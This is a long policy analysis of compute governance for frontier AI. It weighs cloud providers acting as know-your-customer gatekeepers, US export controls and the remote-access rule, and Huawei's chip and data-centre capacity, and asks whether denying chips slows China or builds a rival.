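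The best argument for gatekeeping is that officials would have fewer parties to watch. Albertson and colleagues count 3,313 organisations from 88 countries on the Entity List, and BIS has added an average of 140 Chinese companies a year since 2018. Many have subsidiaries that the list does not name. There are only five hyperscalers and perhaps a few dozen specialist AI clouds. But gatekeeping would shift the work of checking customers to the providers. If 50 providers had 1,000 customers each, officials would audit 50 companies, while the providers would check up to 50,000 customer relationships. How much this reduces officials' work also depends on whether they know who the providers are, and small resellers are poorly documented.

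### The best case for each

Sanctions on end users make the most sense when the targets are few and well known. A frontier developer is much harder to recreate under a new name than a chip trading company, because it needs experienced researchers and usually wants the public to use its models. One listing also applies to every supplier of covered goods, including those the government does not know about. An effective listing would need to cover the developer's subsidiaries and rented compute, which Zhipu's did not clearly do.

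Acting through intermediaries is better when officials do not know who the users are, or when users can change names faster than officials can list them. A cloud provider might notice that a new customer has the same owner, payment details or pattern of use as one it has already turned away. For example, a provider that only checked names against the Entity List as it stood in June 2026 would have had no reason to refuse DeepSeek. Under the remote-access rule, however, a foreign data centre must consider DeepSeek's Chinese headquarters, and renting the company more than 12 million TPP can require a licence even if BIS never lists it.

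## Can the largest providers be removed, or only made gatekeepers?

The United States has cut off supply to intermediaries such as Megaspeed, which is far smaller than Google or Microsoft. The simulations remove the largest hubs first, but in the compute market those are the firms a government has the least reason to remove.

### The cost to lawful customers

Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, roughly 4 million H100 equivalents. Suppose a government wanted to stop one developer that rented 12,000 of them, about as many as Apex's deposit with Megaspeed might have bought. Closing Google would cut off more than 300 times as much compute as the developer rented. That ratio excludes the ordinary computing that large clouds also provide, which the AWS outage of October 2025 disrupted for thousands of organisations.

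Stopping Nvidia's sales would do damage more slowly but more widely, because most developers would struggle to expand, including the American ones that the US government wants to keep ahead of China's. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, opposed even a much narrower measure, a blanket ban on renting cloud compute to Chinese customers. They expected that under such a ban US companies would lose market share while China built its own capacity or found access elsewhere. US officials can no longer monitor or cut off a customer that has left, so closing a hub could reduce their control over compute.

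### Hubs that are their own customers

Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division own most of the compute that their AI labs use. By Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, these three labs had about 3.2 million of the 6.1 million H100 equivalents available to the five leading developers. So for roughly half of the five developers' compute, no separate provider could refuse service. Removing one of these hubs would also close the developer, so a government can't act on an intermediary instead of the end user. To restrict Google DeepMind, for example, it would have to regulate Google.

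A developer with its own data centres would be a poor gatekeeper for itself. Heim and colleagues warn that such developers have an incentive to report falsely. Close partners such as Microsoft and OpenAI have a similar incentive, because both profit from rapid progress. Heim and colleagues propose treating a firm's internal use of compute like a customer's, and adding direct inspections and whistleblower schemes.

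President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was a small step towards this. It required owners of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, about 100,000 H100s, to report its existence and location. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Watching through a hub and denying through it

A government can use a hub without removing it. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes two ways to do so. The government can collect the information that passes through the hub, which the paper calls the panopticon effect, or stop others from using the hub, which it calls the chokepoint effect.

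Their theory does not need a scale-free network. They cite the deletion experiments of 2000, but call the exact statistical form of the degree distribution "irrelevant" as long as links are distributed very unequally. The theory also requires the state to have physical or legal authority over the hub, and laws and agencies that can make use of that authority.

SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments, met both. By 2016 it connected about 11,000 financial institutions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the copy of its records that SWIFT kept in Virginia and used them to trace terrorist funding. In 2012 the European Union, under US pressure, banned financial messaging services for listed Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them without disrupting anyone else's payments.

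The internet met only the first condition in full. US intelligence agencies collected huge amounts of data through American technology companies, but the government lacked suitable institutions to make those companies cut other countries off. Several administrations also believed that an open internet served US interests.

For compute, the US position in 2026 is closer to the reverse. BIS can deny chips to foreign data centres, and the remote-access rule lets it restrict that supply based on which customers the centres serve. But no general rule requires cloud companies to report who is training large models. Investigators had to ask Nvidia for its sales records to find out what Megaspeed had bought.

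Other governments have parts of both powers. The entries below are judgements based on where the firms are and what the law allows.

| Government | Hubs within its authority | Power to watch | Power to deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia, the five hyperscalers, and foreign data centres that need US chips | Partial, mostly through requests for records | Strong for new chips and many foreign customers, weak for domestic customers |
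| Netherlands and Taiwan | ASML and TSMC | Weak, since neither firm sees who uses the compute | Strong for future chip production |
| China | Its own clouds, such as Alibaba and Tencent | Strong at home, where a 2017 law obliges companies to assist intelligence work | Strong at home, weak against developers that use foreign clouds |
| European Union | Data centres on its territory | Limited by its own privacy law | Weak, since sanctions need unanimous agreement |
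| Malaysia and Singapore | Data centres on their territory | Strong if they choose to inspect | Strong under local law, which may not forbid the rental |

Only the United States has a good deal of both powers over foreign developers, but it needs Dutch and Taiwanese cooperation to control chipmaking and help from host governments to inspect data centres.

### How a gatekeeper would work

Egan and Heim modelled their 2023 proposal on the know-your-customer rules that require banks to identify their clients. Heim and colleagues developed it in 2024, adding a duty to protect developers' models from theft. Together, the papers describe a five-step process.

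1. The government sets a threshold, so that small customers escape the checks. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount of compute used to train models like GPT-4 and reviewing the figure regularly. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, which they can convert into total operations, and they could set warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold.
2. The provider verifies any customer likely to cross the threshold. It asks for proof of incorporation, the names of directors and ultimate owners, and the purpose of the work, then checks the answers against public registers and the Entity List.
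3. It keeps records of who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace a harmful model to its developer.
4. It reports very large training runs and customers that fit a high-risk profile. Warning signs might include unexplained funding, strong links to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.
5. It refuses, reduces or pauses service when the rules require it, for example until the developer shows that it has notified the government of a training run.

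The fifth step gives cloud access an advantage over chip exports as a point of control, because a cloud provider can end a rental at any time, whereas a supplier can't recall a chip from a Chinese data centre.

How restrictive gatekeeping is depends mostly on the threshold. Biden's order set the reporting threshold for most models at 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues estimated that reaching it in 90 days would take around 60,000 H100s running at 34 per cent of their maximum speed. If that maximum is 989 trillion operations a second per chip, about 38,000 would be enough at the same utilisation. A site with 300,000 H100 equivalents could reach the threshold in less than two weeks, so a provider would have to check the customer before the work began.

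The remote-access rule limits the rate of computing instead of the total. A customer at the rule's threshold of about 760 H100s would need roughly 12 years to reach 10²⁶ operations at the same utilisation. The rule therefore covers many customers that the early proposals would not have covered.

### The US customer-identification rule and later bills

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have put much of this process into law for providers of "infrastructure as a service", who rent out basic computing resources. According to the law firm Blank Rome, the rule would have required US providers and their foreign resellers to identify their customers and report foreigners who trained large AI models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Commerce could also have restricted access for certain foreign people or countries. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce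 Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) notes that the Secretary of Commerce could have granted exemptions.

The proposal was broader than the researchers wanted because it would have made providers verify every foreign customer, however small, and narrower because it left out domestic customers. Heim and colleagues report criticism that such broad checks would do little against cyber threats, intrude on privacy and make US clouds less competitive.

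Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the proposal rested on a 2021 order about cyberattacks and on parts of Biden's AI order. Trump later revoked the AI order, which removed part of the proposal's legal basis. The remote-access rule fills some of the gap through export licensing, but it concerns data centres abroad, while the 2024 proposal would also have covered US providers at home.

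Congress has considered a weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced on 26 June 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. In IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), Gottheimer says companies need "legal clarity" to make such reports. The bill could help a provider that is willing to report but fears legal trouble, though it would do nothing about one that prefers to keep the customer.

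In August, Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced four bills on export controls and Chinese technology. One would require annual reports on China's AI capabilities, including its data centres, computing capacity and attempts to evade controls, according to *US senators target China tech loopholes* (IANS, 2026). These reports would inform the government but give cloud companies no new duties. *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported in September that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon. Neither the Cloud Security Act nor the Senate package appears to have become law by early December.

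Customer checks have advanced further in chip manufacturing. In January 2025, the day after publishing the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued a rule for chip factories and the companies that package and test chips. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, this rule introduced a customer vetting form, new reporting duties, and lists of approved chip designers and packaging companies.

### What can a provider see?

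Gatekeeping works only if providers can tell which customers to refuse. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and reviewed the privacy policies of several more to find out what data they collect.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment details | Yes | Potentially, much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
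| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, probably with a loss of performance |
| How hard each chip is working | Some providers | Partly, probably with a loss of performance |
| Code and training data | No | Providers normally cannot inspect them |

A provider therefore knows how much compute a customer uses better than it knows who the customer is. This is a problem for a rule based on ownership, because shell companies can hide the ultimate owner. Egan and Heim answer that contracts worth tens of millions of dollars usually involve negotiations with a sales team, which gives the provider time to investigate. For the riskiest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers commission intelligence reports on a client's owners, as some banks do. That is realistic for a few dozen frontier customers but would be much harder for everyone who rents 760 H100s.

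Recognising what a customer is doing is a separate problem. Heim and colleagues cite experiments in which software identified different types of AI workload with 95 per cent accuracy, but they doubt that this is accurate enough for reports to a regulator. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are training runs it must report. A test that is right 95 per cent of the time would flag nine or ten of these, but also about 50 of the other 990, so about five in six alarms would be false.

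The provider could reduce the number by testing only customers with enough chips for a frontier run, asking them to declare what they are doing, and following up on doubtful cases. Under an ownership rule, the provider could skip most of this because it would need to know only who the customer is, how much compute the customer has, and whether an exemption applies.

### Customers that use several providers

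Banks have long had trouble with "structuring", in which a client splits a large transaction into several that are each too small to report. A developer could likewise split a training run among cloud companies. If the run needs *C* operations and each provider must report work of *T* operations or more, the developer needs more than *C*/*T* providers to avoid every report.

Heim and colleagues think a well-chosen threshold makes this impractical. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold were just above what today's largest models use, a developer would have to split the next generation's training across more than ten providers to keep each one under it. Few companies could find that many providers with enough free capacity, let alone coordinate them without anyone noticing.

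This protection wears off for any given level of capability. If better methods meant that matching a particular model took half as much compute each year, a run that once took eleven providers would fit below a single provider's threshold within four years. The government could lower the threshold, but it would then have to check more customers.

Providers could also use private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Egan and Heim warn that US competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals, and recommend official guidance. US competition authorities have set a helpful precedent by saying that well-designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to break the law.

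### Why would a provider turn away revenue?

A provider gives up profit when it refuses a customer. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 12,000 of them bring in about $210 million a year, or $42 million in profit at a 20 per cent margin. If the provider has a one-in-ten chance of being caught serving a customer it should have refused, the fine would have to exceed $420 million to make refusal more profitable. The price, margin and chance are invented, but they show why modest fines would not be enough.

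Banks behaved much as this calculation suggests. Egan and Heim recount that from 1972 to 1985 US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, but customers also became more evasive. Egan and Heim therefore recommend substantial penalties from the start, spot checks, and rewards for employees who report violations.

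Losing access to new chips, the sanction behind the remote-access rule, would deter most cloud companies more than a fine. But a government would hesitate to use that sanction on the largest providers, because it would again harm lawful customers. Fines are a better sanction for those providers if they are large enough.

### Privacy and weaker checks elsewhere

A high threshold limits the loss of privacy because gatekeeping then concerns a few large companies, and European data-protection law, for instance, protects individuals much more than firms. Providers can also count operations without reading a customer's code or data. "Confidential computing", in which the hardware keeps a customer's work secret even from the provider, might eventually let developers prove particular facts about a training run without revealing anything else. In 2024 Heim and colleagues considered this technique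 unproven for large-scale use.

Foreign customers may worry more about the US government than about the provider. European courts have struck down two successive agreements on transferring personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that US providers could report an allied country's customers to that country's own government, which would share some of the information with Washington. This might satisfy allies, but the United States would then depend on them to pass on reports diligently.

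Customers who dislike the checks could move to smaller clouds or to countries with looser rules. A company trying to hide its identity has the most reason to move, so checks that cover only the hyperscalers would mostly inconvenience customers who have nothing to hide. To address this, Heim and colleagues propose a "club" in which only countries that adopt adequate oversight can buy the best chips. The remote-access rule applies a similar condition to individual data centres. Both approaches work only while the United States and its allies make chips that others cannot replace.

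### More power for a few firms and one government

Even effective gatekeeping could give too much power to the gatekeepers. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that compliance costs could keep smaller providers out and strengthen the hyperscalers. They expect the effect on competition to be limited, because the rules would apply only to providers of very large clusters and to customers spending tens of millions of dollars or more.

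That reply addresses the cost of compliance but not providers' power to refuse customers. Heim and colleagues would also let providers enforce their own safety standards through their terms of service. If Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rejected a developer under those standards, it might have nowhere to train a frontier model, even though no court or regulator had found it had broken the law. Some gatekeepers would also be judging their competitors. Google and SpaceX both rent compute to Anthropic, and reporting duties could give them a reason to collect more information about a rival's training runs.

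SWIFT shows the danger of giving one government this much influence. When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, the European Union opposed cutting Iranian banks off again. SWIFT cut them off anyway under the threat of US sanctions, though it said publicly that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. A European developer that depends on American clouds could also lose access if US policy changed. Egan and Heim hope that an international body, like the one that sets standards against money laundering, would give other countries a say. Such a body would be hard to create if the United States and China both saw compute as a source of strategic advantage.

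Egan and Heim still think oversight is worth its drawbacks. They fear that future models could help people build biological weapons or carry out automated cyberattacks, and they prefer controls on cloud access to chip bans because a provider can limit one customer's use and restore it later. Gatekeeping could also, arguably, make existing power less arbitrary. Cloud companies can already refuse customers, and the US government can already withhold chips from foreign data centres. Heim and colleagues want formal rules about when a developer can lose access, and a process for appeals. A customer has neither when a provider declines its business.

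This case is much stronger for a narrow scheme than for a broad one. A high threshold, published criteria and a right of appeal would limit how either the firms or the government could use their position. A low threshold and vague criteria would leave many more lawful customers dependent on the goodwill of a few companies, and would add little safety if most of those customers could never train a dangerous model.

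## How long would a compute chokepoint last?

The simulations of hub removal delete nodes from a network that never grows, but the compute market grows quickly. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grows at the same rate, a provider that owns 25 per cent of it but can't buy new chips will own 10 per cent after one year and 4 per cent after two. Growth would also help that provider's customers if it closed, because within about three months the industry would add as much compute as the provider had owned. However, other buyers may already have reserved much of that new compute.

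A chokepoint weakens as users find new suppliers or need less compute for the same result. It lasts if their demand for compute grows faster than the supply from new suppliers.

### Chinese data centres and chips

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used Huawei's chip sales and satellite images of the site's cooling equipment to estimate its capacity at about 81,000 H100 equivalents. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their 90 per cent range is 36,000 to 141,000, and the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. They thought only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed in depth were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

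Horinger is still big enough for large training runs. If one developer had the whole site and ran its chips at 34 per cent of their maximum speed, it would take about six weeks to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order.

Huawei has more trouble getting chips than getting land or electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the company will make about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Nvidia will produce. Feith, in a piece for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, of 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. If one B300 equals 2.5 H100s, as Cottier and Bye assume, Huawei's output would be at most 400,000 H100 equivalents,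 less than half of Epoch AI's figure.

The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms can make in bulk. Another third use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before US controls took effect or smuggled afterwards. Only about 240,000 chips, or 16 per cent, use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it could make about a million H100 equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers could provide would raise Huawei's output to only 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

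Fabrication is the other limit. SMIC, China's leading foundry, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and its best process fits half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese-made machines will be ready before 2030. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits instead, but its first AI chip built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first. These dates may change, since Huawei presented a faster version of its plan in September 2026 (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*).

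Huawei's chips are already useful for running models. In December 2026, DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on them and said the chips were carrying substantial live traffic. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), requests over a two-hour period averaged about 98,000 input tokens, and the system produced roughly 138 tokens a second per request.

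Training is harder. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for an earlier model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a more recent claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Analysts disagree about how much of a barrier Huawei's software still is. Epoch AI considers it years behind Nvidia's, while Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call it mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

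### New clouds, public money and cheaper training

New cloud providers can appear much faster than new chipmakers. SpaceX became a cloud provider in 2026, when it began renting compute to Anthropic. Governments in the Gulf are also offering energy and capital to attract data centres. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a financial model to estimate where such projects pay off, and finds that how soon a data centre opens matters most. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. The United States and the United Arab Emirates ranked highest, mainly because large projects open soonest there. A developer refused by American clouds might therefore find a willing provider in the Gulf, but that provider would need a US licence for its Nvidia chips.

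Public money has helped China build data centres. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, describes the national East Data West Compute programme and counts 60 "intelligent computing" centres in China in 2023, alongside 633 large data centres. Pinsker Centre's *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, an opinion piece, also mentions energy subsidies and a planned $37 billion investment in data centres at Wuhu. But subsidies do not guarantee enough chips to fill these centres. At Horinger, one of the three zones has so little cooling that it probably holds no powerful AI chips, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses a reported rack occupancy of about 76 per cent for the wider area.

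Cheaper training weakens a chokepoint without any new supply. Suppose a developer needs *G* times its present compute to match today's best model. If its compute grows by a factor of *a* each year, and better methods divide the compute needed for that level of performance by *e* each year, it catches up with today's best after

*t* = ln *G* / ln(*a* × *e*) years

Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's capacity, and Epoch AI's projection implies that Horinger will grow by a factor of about 1.55 a year. If the compute needed to train a given model also halved every year (an invented rate), a developer at Horinger could match what Colossus 2 can train today in about 2.3 years. But if the largest site's power capacity kept doubling every ten months and Horinger's trend also held, the largest site would by then be about 35 times Horinger's size, up from 14 times today.

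Chinese developers have caught up faster than this calculation suggests. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Some Chinese developers own Nvidia chips or rent them abroad, so they don't rely only on Huawei's. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (Pensalwar, 2026) also accuses Chinese laboratories of using deception to copy the abilities of American models, a shortcut that a ban on chip sales would not block.

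### Why the frontier stays hard to reach

A chokepoint lasts longest for a developer that wants to match the newest models. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and a leading model could need millions by 2030. A supplier with enough chips to train a leading model in 2023 may have far too few by then.

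Scale also favours the companies that are already ahead. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in a single year. Alibaba's planned spending per year is about a ninth of the average for the four American companies. Those companies' orders help pay for Nvidia's next chips and its suppliers' next factories, and their engineers find faults in Nvidia's software for it to fix. DeepSeek has started to do the same for Huawei.

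Manufacturing experience also matters, because the share of chips without a defect falls exponentially with chip area. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips are usable, but at the same defect rate only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre AI chips would be. Yield is probably why Huawei made the processor dies in its 2026 chips about 40 per cent smaller than the previous year's, which leaves less room for computing circuits on each die.

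### Replacement times by layer

Nobody appears to have measured how long AI developers take to replace a chip reseller or a hyperscaler. The estimates below are based on the spam trade for resellers and on construction times for hyperscalers. The last three rows are about China, where US controls restrict the alternatives.

| Layer | Likely replacement time | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Days to months | Levchenko and colleagues: spam merchants needed at least five days, and often weeks, to open a new bank account |
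| Small cloud | Days if another has free chips, about three months to fit out a finished building | Epoch AI: its allowance for installing servers at Horinger |
| Hyperscaler | Months if rivals have room, up to about two years if someone must build | Epoch AI: about two years from building shell to full operation at Horinger, 550 days for a similar building at Wuhu |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2028 to 2030 for large volumes, but still well below Nvidia's supply | Epoch AI: Chinese makers' expansion plans |
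| Chip designer | After 2030 for chips as good as Nvidia's | Epoch AI: Huawei's chips stay three to four years behind until at least 2030 |
| Foundry | After 2030 for the most advanced processes | Epoch AI: Chinese lithography machines unlikely before then |

Suppliers at the start of the supply chain take longest to replace, and the market there is also the most concentrated. Advanced packaging may be an exception for China. TSMC dominates it worldwide, but Chinese firms have decades of experience with simpler packaging and can still import most of the machines needed to bond layers of circuits together.

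Public money shortens these times only when it can buy the missing input. Akimitsu argues that upstream inputs are usually such a small part of a product's cost that a higher price barely matters, so the danger is losing the input altogether. A government can easily subsidise expensive memory, but that doesn't help if nobody will sell it. Over a longer period, governments can pay for new factories. Akimitsu finds that concentration in critical minerals comes mostly from where countries built refineries, not from where the ores are, and concludes that industrial policy can change it. China is the chokepoint in that market, since it produces almost all the world's gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors.

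### Does denial buy time or build a rival?

Supporters of denial argue that a delay of a few years is valuable if AI changes the balance of power in that time. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts US AI compute at about nine times China's and argues that this lead will matter more as AI improves. Once AI systems do much of the research, the country with more compute can run many more AI researchers and experiments. It can also put more AI workers into its economy and armed forces. Parrack considers the objection that the effective gap would be smaller because China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate.

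If this view is right, China should stay short of compute while the controls hold and gain quickly when they loosen. Huawei's output and the size of Horinger fit the first prediction well. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, supports the second, estimating that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, also conclude that H200 sales help Chinese firms make up for their lack of compute in the short term.

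According to Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, in Freedom Frequency, the United States has about seven times China's compute but leads by only six to nine months in models. Denial may have set China back by years in hardware, but so far it has set back the capabilities of its best models by months at most. It probably does more to limit how many customers Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run, which a comparison of the best models does not measure.

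Critics expect denial to create the competitor that the United States wants to avoid. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), given to a Senate committee, argues that the country is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. Nvidia profits from that policy, but the argument has some force regardless. Every refusal gives customers a reason to find another supplier, and the United States loses its leverage over those who do.

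On this view, Chinese developers should move to domestic chips, domestic output should rise, and Chinese suppliers should start winning customers abroad. The first two have begun. DeepSeek serves users on Huawei hardware, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that developers are beginning to train models on Chinese chips, and Huawei's output has nearly doubled in a year.

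Exports have hardly started. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei put off selling its AI chips worldwide in September 2026 because it could not meet demand at home. But in December, TechNode reported that Huawei's cloud business was bringing an Ascend computing service overseas. That could let a foreign developer rent compute that no American supplier controls, though only in small amounts while chips are scarce.

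Chinese developers still depend on Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted in July 2025 that they would keep preferring Western chips for training when they could get them, and Epoch AI's later study of Huawei found the same preference. DeepSeek's newly released software also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the company has kept Nvidia as an option.

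Both sides could be right about different periods. Huawei would have to grow extremely fast to catch up this decade. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to approach 100 million H100 equivalents in 2028, growing slightly more than twofold each year. If that growth continued, Huawei would have to multiply its output by about 4.7 every year from 2026 to match Nvidia in 2030. The outcome after 2030 is much less certain. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States then, if it masters advanced lithography and American data centres run short of power.

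The value of a delay also depends on how the United States uses it. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* accepts that controls "might buy time" but recommends more investment in research, education and foreign talent. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy calculate that a one-year delay in opening new data centres would drop the United States from the top of their ranking to fifth. Slow permits and grid connections at home could therefore waste some of the time the controls gain.

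### What would China have built anyway?

Critics of the controls often attribute China's chip industry to them, and supporters often say they caused China's chip shortage. Testing either claim would require knowing what China would have built if Nvidia had been free to sell there.

Huawei was working on an alternative to Nvidia before the United States put it on the Entity List in May 2019. It had released the first version of its AI chip software in 2018. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026), a Chinese news article, dates the industry's alarm about foreign chips to the listing, which may have made Huawei's project more urgent.

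The shortage also has more than one possible cause. Brookings says that limited capital, as well as export controls, constrains Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups. DeepSeek's chief executive, quoted by IFP, said that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". But DeepSeek is an unusual start-up because it grew out of a rich hedge fund, High-Flyer. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that High-Flyer put roughly $180 million into two data centres and built up a stock of chips that only four other Chinese companies could match. A start-up without such a parent might have been short of compute even if chip exports had been unrestricted.

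Stockpiles delay the effect of export controls. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the US restrictions of December 2024 took effect, and Huawei was still using some of them in 2026. Huawei's rising output in 2025 and 2026 therefore does not show that the memory controls failed. Much of their effect will appear only after the stockpile runs out, and other rules may also have changed by then.

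DeepSeek released much more software for Huawei's chips in autumn 2026, after the United States had relaxed its H200 controls, a change Pensalwar dates to a decision by President Trump in December 2025. This is some evidence that denial is not the only reason Chinese companies are switching to Huawei. Shan and Patel mention pressure from inside China as well as outside to build a fully domestic industry, and the internal pressure would continue whatever Washington allowed. But Chinese buyers also had good reason to doubt that the relaxation would last, and approved sales may have been too few to meet their demand.

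Comparing machines that the United States restricts with machines that it doesn't may be more informative. China can freely import hybrid bonders, which join layers of circuits, and has been buying many more of them. Epoch AI reports that China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent by the last quarter. Yet the Chinese company Naura unveiled its own hybrid bonder in March 2026. Industrial policy can explain why a Chinese firm would develop a machine that its customers can still buy abroad, but so can fear that the United States will restrict that machine next.
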